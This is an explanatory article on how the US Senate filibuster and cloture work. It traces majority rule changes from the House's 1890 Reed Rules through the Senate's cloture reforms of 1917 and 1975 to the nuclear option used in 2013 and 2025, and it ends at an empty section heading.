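# Erosion of the US Senate filibuster and pressure to abolish costly minority vetoes

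## How a Senate minority blocks a vote and how a majority can change the rule

The United States Senate has 100 members and passes bills by simple majority, but in practice most bills need 60 supporters. The Senate's rules let members debate a bill more or less without limit, and no motion allows a simple majority to end debate and then pass the bill. A filibuster is any use of those rules to delay or prevent a vote that a majority wants. Cloture, the vote that ends debate, takes 60 votes on most bills, so 41 senators who stick together can block nearly anything the other 59 want to enact.

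A Senate majority can end the filibuster without the minority's consent. By contrast, each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and nobody can take away that veto unless all five agree. Since 2013, Senate majorities of both parties have used a maneuver that senators call the nuclear option to end the minority's power to block nominations (the president's choices of judges and senior officials, whom the Senate must confirm). They have kept the filibuster for ordinary bills, though the same maneuver would work there.

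### Why debate has no general limit

The R Street Institute (2018), a Washington think tank, counted 44 standing Senate rules, most of them very general, on only 70 pages. Rule XIX governs debate and obliges the presiding officer to give the floor to whichever senator asks for it first, even one who plans to talk all night. *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, calls this arguably the most consequential of the standing rules. A senator may speak only twice on the same question in one legislative day, but each speech can last as long as the senator can stand and keep talking.

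The limit of two speeches per senator on the same question in a legislative day is weak. A senator who has used both can usually offer an amendment, which counts as a new question and gives every senator two more speeches. The majority can keep the count from resetting overnight by recessing instead of adjourning, since a legislative day ends only when the Senate adjourns and can last several calendar days.

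In the House of Representatives, a simple majority can end debate at any time by a motion to order the previous question. The closest equivalent in the Senate is the motion to table, which also takes a simple majority and cannot be debated. But tabling a proposal in the Senate kills it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. A Senate majority can therefore cut off debate at once only on a proposal it wants to defeat.

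Debate can also end when a senator gives up the floor and nobody else wants it, because precedent then requires the presiding officer to call the vote, according to *Republicans Don’t Need Cloture to Overcome SAVE America Act Filibuster* on the website Legislative Procedure. In principle, a majority could therefore wait for its opponents to tire, but in recent decades majorities have relied on cloture whenever they wanted to end a filibuster of an ordinary bill. A few laws also prevent filibusters of particular kinds of business by capping debate. The Budget Act of 1974, for example, allows 50 hours on a budget resolution.

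### Unanimous consent and holds

If every senator used these rights to the full, the Senate would get very little done, so it sets its own rules aside by unanimous consent. A senator, usually the majority leader, asks for consent to pass a bill, vote at a fixed hour, or allow only certain amendments. If nobody objects at that moment, the request is granted without a vote. A single objection blocks it, and the ordinary rules, including unlimited debate, then apply.

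Leaders want to know about objections before they make a request on the floor, so each party's staff first emails its senators an alert called the "hotline". A senator who would object tells the party leader, and that message is a hold. The Congressional Research Service, in *“Holds” in the Senate*, traces written holds to the late 1950s, when Lyndon Johnson was majority leader and senators used them for routine requests about the schedule. Holds have since become more like threats. The majority leader decides whether to honor a hold and usually does, because overriding one means going through the cloture process and using scarce floor time, and another bill that already has 60 supporters is nearly always waiting.

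Delay is a bigger problem for nominations because presidents send the Senate thousands of them a year. More than half are military promotions and appointments, and the Senate approves most nominations in large batches by unanimous consent. A senator can refuse consent for a whole category, such as every nominee to one department, by placing a blanket hold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Holds on Nominations* (2023), a contested nomination that the Senate takes up singly usually needs two roll-call votes of about 15 minutes each, with up to two hours of debate between them. A hundred such nominations could take 250 hours of floor time. One senator can therefore cause serious delay even when a majority would confirm every nominee. In September 2025 the majority weakened the blanket hold considerably by giving itself a way to consider most executive nominees in groups without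 unanimous consent.

Holds were once secret, and the Senate tried to end that secrecy in 2007 and again in 2011. Under the 2011 order, a senator must publish a hold within two session days of sending the written notice to the party leader. Senators published just 34 notices in 2015 and 2016, which almost certainly understates how many holds they placed. Senators may be able to place a hold by phone or by replying to the hotline instead of sending a letter. Party leaders are responsible for enforcing the order, but senators expect their leaders to protect senators' interests.

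### Cloture under Rule XXII

When unanimous consent fails, the majority leader turns to Rule XXII of the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*. Sixteen senators sign a motion to close debate, called a cloture motion, and present it while the matter in question is before the Senate. If they file it on a Monday, the vote comes on Wednesday, one hour after the Senate meets, and the Senate can take up other business in the meantime. Nobody may debate the cloture motion itself.

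Cloture on a bill requires three-fifths of the senators "duly chosen and sworn", which means 60 votes unless two or more seats are vacant. Because the threshold depends on the Senate's whole membership rather than on how many senators vote, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Supporters must therefore get 60 senators into the chamber, while opponents, strictly speaking, don't have to attend.

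After a successful vote to end debate, the Senate can spend up to 30 more hours on the bill, including time for roll calls and other procedure as well as speeches. Each senator may speak for at most an hour, and amendments must be germane, meaning related to the subject at hand. The Senate votes on the bill only when the time runs out or the opponents give up, and a simple majority is then enough to pass it.

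A determined minority can usually make the majority do all this twice. Before the Senate can debate a bill, it must agree to take it up through a motion to proceed, which is also open to unlimited debate. The majority leader now almost always files for cloture on that motion as soon as he makes it. If he wins, he must file again on the bill itself. Even a bill with 60 firm supporters can therefore take up to 60 hours of floor time, on top of two waiting periods. Rule XXII has a faster track for motions to proceed, but it requires the signatures of the minority leader and at least seven other senators from outside the majority, so it is little use against an organized opposition.

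The thresholds differ by type of business. These were in force in late 2026:

| Senators want to end debate on | Votes needed for cloture | If all 100 vote | Further consideration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill, or a motion to take one up | Three-fifths of all senators in office | 60 | Up to 30 hours |
| A nomination | A majority of those voting | 51 | Up to 2 hours for most single nominations, up to 30 for the highest posts |
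| A change to the text of the standing rules | Two-thirds of those present and voting | 67 | Up to 30 hours |

The two-thirds requirement for rule changes dates from 1975, when the Senate lowered the cloture threshold for everything else. Some senators feared that easier cloture would also make it easier to loosen the rule again, and they won the higher threshold for rule changes as a compromise. On paper, if all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a rule change that 66 support.

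Waiting for a new Congress does not help the majority much. The House adopts its rules afresh every two years, but the Senate treats itself as a continuing body. Under Rule V, its rules carry over from one Congress to the next unless senators change them as the rules provide.

### Rule text and precedent

The table's row for nominations does not match the printed rules. Rule XXII requires a three-fifths vote for cloture on any "measure, motion, other matter pending before the Senate", with an exception for changes to the rules but none for nominations. A precedent allows a majority to invoke cloture on a Supreme Court nominee, although the text of the rule would require 60 votes.

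A precedent is a past decision about what a rule means in a given situation. Most arise from points of order. A senator who thinks that someone is breaking a rule, or is about to, raises a point of order, and the presiding officer rules on it, following the advice of the Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who keeps track of earlier decisions. Any senator can usually appeal the ruling to the full Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025), decisions that the Senate makes by its own vote carry the most authority, followed by rulings that nobody put to a vote, and then by a presiding officer's answers to senators' questions.

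The Senate is the final judge of what its rules mean, and it usually decides by simple majority. If senators oppose a change to the text of Rule XXII, ending debate on it takes two-thirds of those voting, but 51 votes can be enough to change how the Senate interprets the existing text. Some of these changes are hard to call reinterpretations, since "three-fifths" does not ordinarily mean "more than half," but the losing minority cannot appeal to anyone outside the Senate under this procedure.

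### The nuclear option, step by step

Any majority willing to overrule the presiding officer could in theory rewrite Senate practice at will, but getting to the vote is difficult. Majorities have settled on a six-step procedure, which Democrats first used in 2013. The votes below are from September 11, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service recorded them in *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025). Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, wanted a simple majority to be enough for cloture on a resolution that would let the Senate take up 48 nominations together.

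1. The majority holds a cloture vote and loses it. Thune's side had 52 votes to 47, short of 60. Thune himself voted no, because only a senator on the winning side may ask for the vote again.
2. The leader moves to reconsider the failed vote. A cloture motion allows no debate, so a motion to reconsider one allows none either. It passed, 52 to 45.
3. Before the second cloture vote starts, the leader raises a point of order that the threshold for this class of business is a simple majority. Under the rules and precedents as they stand at that moment, this is wrong.
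4. The presiding officer rules against the point of order.
5. The leader appeals the ruling.
6. Senators vote at once on whether the ruling should stand. Only 45 voted to uphold it and 53 voted against, so the ruling fell and a new precedent took its place.

The Senate then repeated the cloture vote. The tally was 53 to 43, still short of 60, and this time it was enough.

The rest of the procedure depends on the motion to reconsider, because senators can normally debate an appeal for as long as they like. If Thune had raised his point of order straight after the first cloture vote failed, the minority could have filibustered the appeal. He would have needed 60 votes to end that filibuster, and a leader with 60 votes does not need the nuclear option. A motion to table the appeal needs only a majority and allows no debate, but it would not have helped. Under Rule XX, reprinted in the Senate's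 compilation of precedents, *Riddick's Senate Procedure* (U.S. Senate, 1992), tabling an appeal affirms the presiding officer's ruling, which the majority wants to overturn.

The majority can prevent a filibuster of its appeal by using a narrower precedent, under which an appeal is undebatable if it arises in connection with an undebatable question. The majority votes to reconsider the cloture motion, which brings that undebatable motion back before the Senate. Any appeal made before the second cloture vote is then undebatable too. *Majority Cloture for Nominations*, the Congressional Research Service's account of the 2013 change, observed that nobody appeared to have made an appeal at that point before. It also identified the opponents' inability to prolong debate on the appeal as a key feature of the episode. The majority had 52 votes on the appeal, too few to end debate if the appeal had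 been debatable.

Other Senate procedures also allow a majority to act without debate. When a point of order raises a new question, the presiding officer may let the senators decide it, and a majority can then table it without debate. Two days before the votes above, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected that Thune's resolution was legislative business, which would have made it subject to the 60-vote threshold. The presiding officer found no earlier decision on the point and put it to the Senate. Thune moved to table and won, 53 to 46. Tabling worked for the majority here because it killed the minority's objection.

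The same procedure can be used for bills. When cloture fails on a bill, a majority can vote to reconsider, and the leader could then raise a point of order that cloture on bills takes a simple majority. The name "nuclear" reflects the view of some senators and observers that such proceedings may rely on novel steps, perhaps against existing rules and precedents, and may weaken rights that every senator has held. The procedure is not technically difficult, and in 2025 steps two to six took a single day.

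In October 2025, during a month-long government shutdown, President Donald Trump asked Senate Republicans to end the filibuster for legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Republicans Resist Trump’s Fresh Call to Kill Filibuster* (2025) described a largely unwelcoming response, and Thune repeated his opposition. By August 2026 Trump wanted the filibuster abolished to pass a voter ID bill, and some senators had begun to put their positions in writing, as Roll Call reported in *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). At the end of October 2026, most bills still needed 60 votes for cloture.

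Thune's party had used the maneuver for nominations, and its own president was demanding it for bills, but the 60-vote threshold for bills remained. According to a thesis called remote majoritarianism, the filibuster exists only because a majority of senators, who could end it, choose to keep it. A majority that repeatedly loses bills to the filibuster has a clear reason to abolish it, and majorities have already done so for nominations of judges and officials. If the thesis is right, we need to explain why they have kept it for bills.

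## The House ends the disappearing quorum, 1890

Senate majorities have kept the filibuster for bills even though it obstructs them. In the House of Representatives, by contrast, a narrow Republican majority abolished the disappearing quorum, the minority's best means of stopping business, in 1890. The Democrats restored it when they took control, had it used against them, and abolished it again in 1894.

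The disappearing quorum was a tactic that exploited how the House counted attendance. Under the Constitution, the House can do business only with a quorum, a majority of its members. A member who sat in the chamber but did not answer during a roll call counted as absent. If enough members kept silent, the roll call showed no quorum and the vote had no effect.

The magazine American Heritage traces the disappearing quorum to former president John Quincy Adams, who as a House member in 1832 broke the rule that members present must vote. Speakers did not enforce that rule. When Thaddeus Stevens asked for enforcement in 1850, the Speaker replied that earlier Congresses had considered it entirely impracticable, according to *The Quorum*, a chapter in Hinds' Precedents, the official compilation of House rulings. Refusing to vote also took much less effort than a Senate filibuster, because nobody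 had to make a speech.

Minorities combined silence with dilatory motions, made only to use up time. During the fight over the Kansas–Nebraska bill in 1854, the House held 101 roll calls in one legislative day. In 1858 a member asked the House to excuse him from voting on whether to excuse a second member from voting on whether to excuse a third. The Speaker ruled that the member was entitled to ask.

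### The vote on Smith v. Jackson

On January 29, 1890, the Republicans called up a disputed election in West Virginia. Their resolution would have taken the seat from James Jackson, a Democrat, and given it to Charles Smith, a Republican. Charles Crisp, a Georgia Democrat, forced a vote on whether the House should consider the case at all. The Congressional Record for that day has four counts in a row:

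| Question | For | Against | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill creating land offices in Colorado (roll call) | 187 | 98 | 285 |
| Block reconsideration of that bill (roll call) | 181 | 101 | 282 |
| Take up Smith v. Jackson (members rise and are counted) | 136 | 124 | 260 |
| Take up Smith v. Jackson (roll call) | 162 | 3 | 165 |

In the standing count, 124 members opposed taking up the case, but only three voted no on the roll call that followed. The Democrats were still present, but they would have lost by about a dozen votes if they had voted, and staying silent gave them a chance of stopping the case.

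The House had 330 seats, so a majority of the full membership was 166. The first tally on the roll call was 165. Three members then withdrew their votes, and the Speaker announced a result of 161 to 2 in the Republicans' favor. The Republicans still could not proceed because too few members had voted.

When the minority refuses to vote, the majority party has to supply the whole quorum. A party with 170 seats, for example, can no longer do so once five of its members are missing. The Republicans had already had trouble making a quorum on January 29. One was ill in his room, and two others voted to help make the quorum even though they had paired, meaning that each had agreed with an opponent that neither would vote.

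### Reed counts the silent members

Crisp pointed out that there was no quorum. Speaker Thomas Reed, a Maine Republican, told the clerk to record the names of members who were present and refusing to vote, and he began to read them out. James McCreary of Kentucky denied that Reed had any right to count him as present. Reed said he was merely stating a fact and asked, "Does he deny it?" Others called the ruling revolutionary. Joseph Outhwaite of Ohio protested that he had been out of the chamber during the roll call, and the final list in the House Journal does not include him. The 41 names on that list took the total well past the 166 needed for a quorum.

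No Speaker had ever counted silent members to make a vote valid. James Blaine, a Republican, had refused in 1875, when Democrats were using the tactic against a Republican bill on election security. He warned that a Speaker with the power to look behind the roll call would put the House on "the very brink of a volcano".

Reed made two main arguments. The Constitution lets the House compel absent members to attend, and he said this power would be worthless if members could attend and still count as absent. He also pointed out that the House had often passed bills on votes too small for a quorum because nobody objected. Those bills could be valid only if members who had not voted were present. Ghosts of DC's *Czar Reed* quotes him mocking the Democrats' position as metaphysics "which admits of corporeal presence and parliamentary absence".

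Crisp replied that the tactic could not defeat a real majority, because the Republicans needed only to bring their own members to the chamber. He called the minority's silence "only a temporary thwarting" of the majority's purposes. His arithmetic was right, so the disappearing quorum was a weaker veto than the modern filibuster, which can stop a majority even when all its members attend. But if the majority was narrow, a few illnesses could decide whether it was able to govern.

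His other objection was that a Speaker could abuse the method. A roll call leaves a list that anyone can check, whereas Reed's method relied on what the Speaker said he saw. Crisp quoted James Garfield, the future president, who had asked of such a Speaker in 1880, "Who is to control his seeing?" Outhwaite's protest showed that mistakes could happen. The House could correct them, however, and in February 1891 it struck two names from Reed's lists after a member objected that the men had not been in the hall.

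Garfield had been arguing against John Randolph Tucker, a Virginia Democrat. In 1880, when Democrats controlled the House, Tucker proposed counting silent members toward a quorum. Leading Republicans opposed him, including Reed, who argued that the Constitution required "not the visible presence of members, but their judgment and their votes". Crisp read these words back to Reed in 1890, by which time the parties had roughly switched positions.

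Crisp appealed Reed's ruling to the full House. After debate that ran into the next day, William McKinley moved to table the appeal, and the motion carried, 162 to 0. That was also short of the 166 needed for a quorum, so Reed again counted silent members. The vote that approved the new counting method was therefore valid only under that method.

### The Reed Rules and the Supreme Court

On February 14, 1890, the House put the ruling into its written rules as part of a general revision, the Reed Rules. The clerk would now note enough silent members to make a quorum if any member demanded it or the Speaker suggested it. The revision also let the Speaker refuse dilatory motions, and it set a quorum of only 100 for the Committee of the Whole, the form in which the House debates and amends many bills. Both Democrats on the Rules Committee dissented.

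A dispute over import duties brought the count before the courts. In May 1890 the House had passed a law taxing worsted cloth as wool by 138 votes to 0, and Reed had counted another 74 members who were present but not voting, for a total of 212. Importers in New York contested the higher duty, and the case turned partly on whether the House had validly passed the law. The Supreme Court held that it had in *United States v. Ballin* (1892). Justice David Brewer reasoned that the House can act once a majority is present, whether or not those members choose to take part, and that a majority of the quorum can then pass a bill.

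The Constitution does not specify how to establish that a majority is present. Brewer concluded that the House could choose any method reasonably certain to establish it, as long as the method respected constitutional limits and fundamental rights. He confined the decision to the written rule and expressly did not address what a Speaker might do on his own authority, so the Supreme Court upheld the rule of February 14 without deciding whether Reed had been entitled to make his ruling of January 29.

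### The Democrats restore the tactic and abandon it

The Democrats won the House in November 1890 and dropped the rule in the next Congress, with Crisp as Speaker. They held more than two-thirds of the seats and could usually make a quorum alone. Their majority shrank in the 1893–1895 Congress, and Reed, now leading the minority, had the Republicans sit silent as the Democrats once had. Hinds' Precedents describes the result as an "impossible situation".

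On April 17, 1894, with Crisp still Speaker, the House resumed counting silent members. The new rule partly addressed Garfield's question by requiring the Speaker, before each roll call, to name two members, one from each side if practicable, to note who was in the hall but did not answer. The Republicans regained control in the following Congress and restored the simpler wording of 1890, which later Congresses kept.

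### Three explanations

In *Turning the Legislative Thumbscrew* (1997), Douglas Dion argues that the size of a majority helps explain when it restricts minority rights. In his account, small majorities are more cohesive because a few defections can defeat them. A minority that cannot win over members of the majority turns to obstruction, and the majority then changes the rules to stop it. Dion tested this on the House from 1837 to 1895, including cases in which an expected rule change never came, and then on the Senate and on parliaments in Britain and Austria. In his concluding chapter, *Final Thoughts* (2010), he finds support for the thesis across legislatures but accepts that the model leaves out particular events that affected the outcome.

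The events of 1890 fit Dion's account closely. The Republican majority was narrow, it held together on the vote to table Crisp's appeal, and it changed the rules in direct response to obstruction. The Democrats' later choices also fit, but less neatly. They gave up the count when their majority was huge and returned to it when their majority was smaller, though still much larger than Reed's had been.

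Sarah Binder (1996), in *The Partisan Basis of Procedural Choice*, puts more weight on immediate partisan need. Using data on House rules from 1789 to 1990, she found that short-term party goals shaped minority rights, within limits set by the rules each majority inherited. Members' calculations about their future needs had little effect. This helps explain why both parties reversed themselves between 1880 and 1890, and why the Republicans went ahead even though they might soon be in the minority, as they were a year later.

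Binder's *Institutionalizing Party in the Nineteenth-Century House* (1997) also predicts how individual members will vote. It expects restrictions on the minority to divide the parties sharply, and expansions of minority rights to come from the minority together with a few defectors from the majority. The first prediction matches 1890, but the second is hard to reconcile with the following Congress, in which a large Democratic majority let the minority use the disappearing quorum again. Perhaps the Democrats thought this would do them little harm, since they had so many members to spare.

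In *Institutional Change in the House of Representatives, 1867–1998*, Eric Schickler (2000) predicts that the House will give the majority party more control when the median voter moves closer to that party's typical member. The median voter is the member in the middle when all members are ordered by their political views. Schickler compared this prediction with party-based theories, using rule changes meant to strengthen or weaken the majority party's control of the agenda. Shifts in the median mattered most, and polarization between the parties had a smaller and less reliable effect.

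The Reed Rules do not show which of these explanations is right. The Republicans had just taken the House from the Democrats, which moved the median toward them, but they were also a small, united majority that urgently needed to win votes. Majorities that are weak as well as small would be a better test because, as *Cohesion or Reciprocity?* (2021) points out, Dion expects the minority to lose rights when the majority is small, while Binder expects it to gain rights when the majority party loses strength.

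The effects of the change are clearer than its causes. In *Procedure, Power, and Policy in the Post-Reconstruction United States House of Representatives* (2024), Patrick Ramjug compared the coalitions that passed bills with those that rival theories predicted. He concluded that the majority party dominated the House from about the time of the Reed Rules until 1932, and that policy probably reflected the views of that party's median member rather than those of the House as a whole.

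### Why the House went further than the Senate

Reed faced fewer obstacles than a Senate leader would have. House majorities had been able to end debate by ordering the previous question since the early nineteenth century, and Republicans did so on the Colorado bill just before they called up Smith v. Jackson. Once silent members counted toward a quorum and the Speaker could refuse dilatory motions, the minority had few ways left to block a united majority. A similar quorum ruling in the Senate would have left debate unlimited.

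The timing also helped Reed. On January 29 the new House had been meeting for nearly two months without adopting rules, so he was working under general parliamentary law, which gave him more room to reject the old practice. A Senate majority doesn't have a period without rules of its own, because the Senate's rules carry over from one Congress to the next.

Reed also both led the majority and presided over the House, so he could make the new ruling himself, and his party only had to table the appeal to keep it in place. A Senate majority using the nuclear option, by contrast, has to vote down the presiding officer's ruling.

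The difference between the chambers soon affected a major bill. In July 1890 Reed's House narrowly passed a bill for federal supervision of congressional elections, largely to protect Black voters in the South. Democrats filibustered it in the Senate that winter, and in January 1891 a few Republicans joined them in setting it aside. Wendy Hazard, in *Thomas Brackett Reed, Civil Rights, and the Fight for Fair Elections*, places Reed in the long struggle over the right to vote, which was also behind the obstruction of 1875.

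## The cloture rules of 1917 and 1975

House majorities abolished the disappearing quorum. Senators who wanted to end filibusters also claimed, in 1917 and 1975, that a simple majority could rewrite the rules. Both times they settled for a rule that made filibustering harder but still allowed it.

### The motion the Senate dropped in 1806

The early Senate had a motion for the previous question, which House majorities still use to end debate. In 1805 Aaron Burr, the outgoing vice president, advised senators to clean up their rules and noted that they had used this motion only once in four years. They dropped it when they revised the rules in 1806. *The Constitutional Option to Change Senate Rules and Procedures* (Gold and Gupta, 2004) records arguments on both sides of whether the motion could have ended debate. Sarah Binder, in testimony published by Brookings as *The History of the Filibuster*,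 says that neither chamber used it that way in 1805. She concludes that senators removed it by mistake, not to protect minorities.

For about three decades the change made little difference. The Senate was small, it had less business than today, and senators expected debates to end in a vote. Binder dates the first real filibuster to 1837, when Andrew Jackson's opponents tried to stop his supporters from striking an old censure of him from the Senate's journal. His supporters stocked a committee room with food and coffee for a long night, and his opponents gave up around midnight.

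By the time senators wanted the motion back, a minority could filibuster any attempt to restore it. Henry Clay threatened to revive it in 1841 to pass a bank bill. William King of Alabama told him to make arrangements at his boarding house for the winter, and Clay's own party persuaded him to back down. Three more attempts failed between 1850 and 1883. In January 1891 Nelson Aldrich, a Republican, planned to have a majority declare that debate on the federal elections bill had gone on long enough, but the Senate set the bill aside, 35 to 34, before he could try. *"Entrenchment" of Senate Procedure and the "Nuclear Option" for Change* (Beth 2005) explains that a proposal to limit debate is itself considered under rules that have no such limit.

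Even so, a determined majority could usually outlast its opponents. Eric Schickler reports in *The Past and Future of the Senate Filibuster* (Scholars Strategy Network) that almost half of the landmark laws of 1881 to 1917 passed the Senate with less than two-thirds support. But outlasting a filibuster takes time, and in March 1917 the majority had only two days.

### The armed ship bill and the first cloture rule

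On March 2, 1917, the Senate took up President Woodrow Wilson's bill to arm American merchant ships against German submarines. The House had passed it overwhelmingly, and 76 of the 96 senators signed a statement supporting it. Eleven senators, led by Robert La Follette of Wisconsin, feared the bill would draw the country into the war. They kept the debate going until noon on March 4, when that Congress expired and the bill died.

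Wilson blamed "a little group of willful men, representing no opinion but their own", and demanded a rule change. Students at the University of Illinois hanged La Follette in effigy. The filibuster achieved little beyond provoking this anger, since Wilson armed the ships under existing laws and the United States entered the war a month later.

The new Senate met the next day in a special session, still with no way to stop a filibuster, including one against a new rule. Thomas Walsh, a Montana Democrat, proposed what senators now call the constitutional option. The Constitution lets each house determine its own rules, and Walsh argued that every new Senate could adopt its rules by majority vote, as every new House does. Until it did, it would work under general parliamentary law, which includes the previous question motion. He wanted the Senate to readopt all its old rules except Rule XXII,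 then pass a new Rule XXII with a procedure for ending debate.

Walsh's critics replied that the Senate never goes out of existence, because two-thirds of its members stay in office after each election. Some of them wanted a cloture rule but disliked his method. Warren Harding, the future president, said the Senate would first have to enter a state of chaos. Francis Warren of Wyoming warned that if the old rules had lapsed, senators could debate each one again.

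The Senate never voted on Walsh's theory. Each party appointed five negotiators, and on March 8 the Senate adopted their compromise by 76 votes to 3, with La Follette against. Two-thirds of the senators voting could now end debate on a pending measure, after which each senator had one hour to speak.

The majority, though large and angry, probably settled for two-thirds because too few senators supported anything stronger. By Binder's account, about 40 of the 96 senators supported cloture by simple majority. They dropped the idea in return for a promise that opponents would not obstruct the compromise. A two-thirds rule would also have been enough to defeat La Follette's group, since it required 64 votes and the bill had 76 supporters. It allowed the Senate to stop eleven members from blocking a bill, but a group of 33 could still block one.

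Gold and Gupta argue that Walsh's threat forced the change, but their evidence for 1917 is thin and comes mainly from two senators of the 1950s who were promoting the same maneuver. Gold himself had advised Bill Frist, the Republican leader whose threat to end filibusters of judicial nominees led to a truce in 2005. Public anger and the approach of war could explain the new rule without Walsh's threat. But his proposal did give senators something Clay had lacked, a possible answer to anyone who threatened to filibuster the rule change itself.

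### Filibusters against civil rights

Senators rarely managed to use the 1917 cloture rule, although The Spectator (1917), a London weekly, announced that filibustering was "prevented for the future". The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Examining the Filibuster* (2010) counts about ten cloture motions per decade from the 1920s through the 1950s. Only five succeeded before 1964, none of them on a civil rights bill.

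Most legislation did not need cloture. Wawro (2010) told the same committee that many significant laws passed by fairly narrow majorities between 1917 and 1946, because opponents did not always filibuster. Southern Democrats nearly always filibustered civil rights bills, often with help from conservative Republicans. They blocked bills against lynching in 1922, 1935 and 1938, and bills against poll taxes, which kept many Black southerners from voting, in 1942, 1944 and 1946. Gold and Gupta also count eleven filibusters of bills against racial discrimination between 1946 and 1975.

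The 1917 rule allowed cloture on a "pending measure", and in 1948 the presiding officer, Arthur Vandenberg, ruled that this did not include a motion to take up a bill. Opponents of a bill could therefore filibuster that motion with no risk of cloture. In 1949 the Senate made these motions subject to cloture, but it raised the threshold from two-thirds of those voting to two-thirds of all senators. It also exempted motions to take up rule changes from cloture, which made the filibuster harder to reform.

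The Senate finally voted to end a civil rights filibuster on June 10, 1964. Opponents had held up the Civil Rights Act, which banned segregation in public places and discrimination in employment, for 60 working days, the longest filibuster in Senate history. The Democrats were split, so supporters needed Republican votes. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, negotiated changes to the bill and delivered 27 of the 33 Republican votes. Cloture passed 71 to 29, four votes more than the required two-thirds, and the bill soon became law.

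### The majority's claim gains votes

Meanwhile, liberal senators in both parties had revived Walsh's argument. At the start of most Congresses from 1953 they asked the Senate to accept that a majority could change its rules, or could at least end debate on a rule change. Gold and Gupta give these votes:

| Year | What reformers wanted | With the reformers | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | To consider new rules for a new Senate | 21 | 70 |
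| 1957 | The same | 38 | 55 |
| 1959 | The same | 36 | 60 |
| 1963 | To keep alive the question of whether a majority could end debate on a rule change | 42 | 53 |
| 1967 | To let a majority set a two-hour limit on debate over taking up a rule change | 37 | 61 |
| 1969 | To uphold a ruling that a majority had invoked cloture on a rule change | 45 | 53 |
| February 20, 1975 | To let a majority force a vote on taking up a rule change | 51 | 42 |

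The threat in 1959 was greater than the figure for that year suggests. The 1958 elections had brought in many new Democrats, and Vice President Richard Nixon had said that a new Senate could set its rules by majority vote. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, stopped the reformers with a compromise. It restored the threshold of two-thirds of those voting and allowed cloture on rule changes. In return, southern senators got the sentence in Rule V that carries the rules over from one Congress to the next. Some senators who might have backed the constitutional option supported Johnson's compromise instead, and it passed 72 to 22.

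In 1969 the Senate voted 51 to 47 for cloture on a rule change, far short of the required two-thirds. Vice President Hubert Humphrey announced that the motion had succeeded anyway, but the Senate overruled him the same day. A friendly presiding officer could do little for the reformers without a majority willing to support his ruling.

### Rockefeller and the fight of 1975

By 1975 the reformers had better prospects. The 1974 elections, held after the Watergate scandal, had brought in many Democrats who favored reform, according to R Street Institute's *Unring the bell*. Filibusters had also become more common since leaders began to take up other bills on a second track while one was blocked. Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat, and James Pearson, a Kansas Republican, proposed cloture by three-fifths of those voting. They did not want to abolish the filibuster. Mondale valued it because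 it had helped progressives defeat bills against school busing, according to KTVZ's *How a group of senators in 1975 came up with a rule*.

On February 20 Pearson moved that the Senate take up the proposal, and that it vote immediately, without debate, on whether to do so. Beth points out that the motion was circular, because it set the terms for its own consideration before the Senate had adopted it. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, supported a three-fifths rule but thought that letting a simple majority close debate would destroy the Senate's uniqueness. He raised a point of order against the motion.

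Vice President Nelson Rockefeller said that the point of order raised a constitutional question, which the Senate had to decide. Senators could debate it or table it. Rockefeller announced that he would treat a vote to table as approval of Pearson's procedure and would then put Pearson's motion to an immediate vote. The Senate tabled the point of order, 51 to 42, accepting the majority's claim for the first time.

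James Allen, an Alabama Democrat, stopped the reformers within minutes. He asked Rockefeller to divide Pearson's motion into two parts. The first part proposed to take up the resolution, and Rockefeller agreed that senators could debate that part. Allen talked until the Senate adjourned for the day, which killed the motion.

Mondale tried again on February 24 with a version that also ruled out amendments and other motions. Mansfield objected again, and the Senate tabled his point of order, 48 to 40. Allen responded with quorum calls and motions to recess or postpone. On February 26 Mansfield raised a third point of order, and the Senate tabled it, 46 to 43. Rockefeller had ignored Allen's three attempts to speak before this roll call. Russell Long of Louisiana complained that the Senate now had "one-man cloture", and Rockefeller apologized for any discourtesy.

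The reformers had won three votes in a week, but with fewer supporters each time, and they still had not reached a vote on their proposal. On February 28 the leaders of both parties offered a compromise, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975*. Cloture would require three-fifths of all senators, the threshold for rule changes would stay at two-thirds of those voting, and the Senate would reverse its acceptance of the majority's claim.

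The Senate reversed itself on Mansfield's point of order before it adopted the new cloture rule. On March 3 it reconsidered its last vote to table the point of order and this time refused, 51 to 40. Two days later it upheld the point of order, 53 to 43. On March 7 it adopted the new rule by 56 votes to 27, a tally that Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 55* confirms.

The 1975 concession was smaller than it looks. With all 100 senators voting, the number of votes needed to end a filibuster fell from 67 to 60. With 90 voting, both rules required 60, and when many senators were absent, the new rule was stricter. Only 83 senators voted on the compromise itself, and 56 of them could have ended a filibuster under the old rule.

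### Why both sides settled

The events of 1975 are much better evidence than those of 1917 that a credible threat of majority action can lead to a negotiated weakening of the filibuster. Mansfield agreed to compromise only after losing three votes. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, then the Democratic whip, warned opponents that rejecting the deal would eventually lead to cloture by simple majority, and a threshold of 51 would have been much worse for them than 60.

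The reformers' reasons for accepting the deal are less obvious. Dick Clark of Iowa, a reformer, said that they had already won the crucial votes and did not need to compromise, but he went along because the leaders thought the situation was explosive. The shrinking majorities suggest that Clark was too confident. Most reformers also wanted only a lower threshold, so the deal gave them much of what they had asked for. Beth suggests that senators would accept letting a majority control the rules as a revolutionary step but not as a permanent practice.

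The two sides never agreed on what the reversal meant. Mondale insisted that it could not erase a constitutional right or the two earlier votes in his favor. The Congressional Research Service treats the vote of March 5 as controlling because it came last. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts had already pointed out a deeper problem for the filibuster's defenders, which was that the Senate overruled Humphrey in 1969 by simple majority, so a majority had decided how many votes it takes to end debate. The 1975 reversal was also decided by simple majority, and it could not prevent a later majority from deciding differently.

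### Filibusters after cloture

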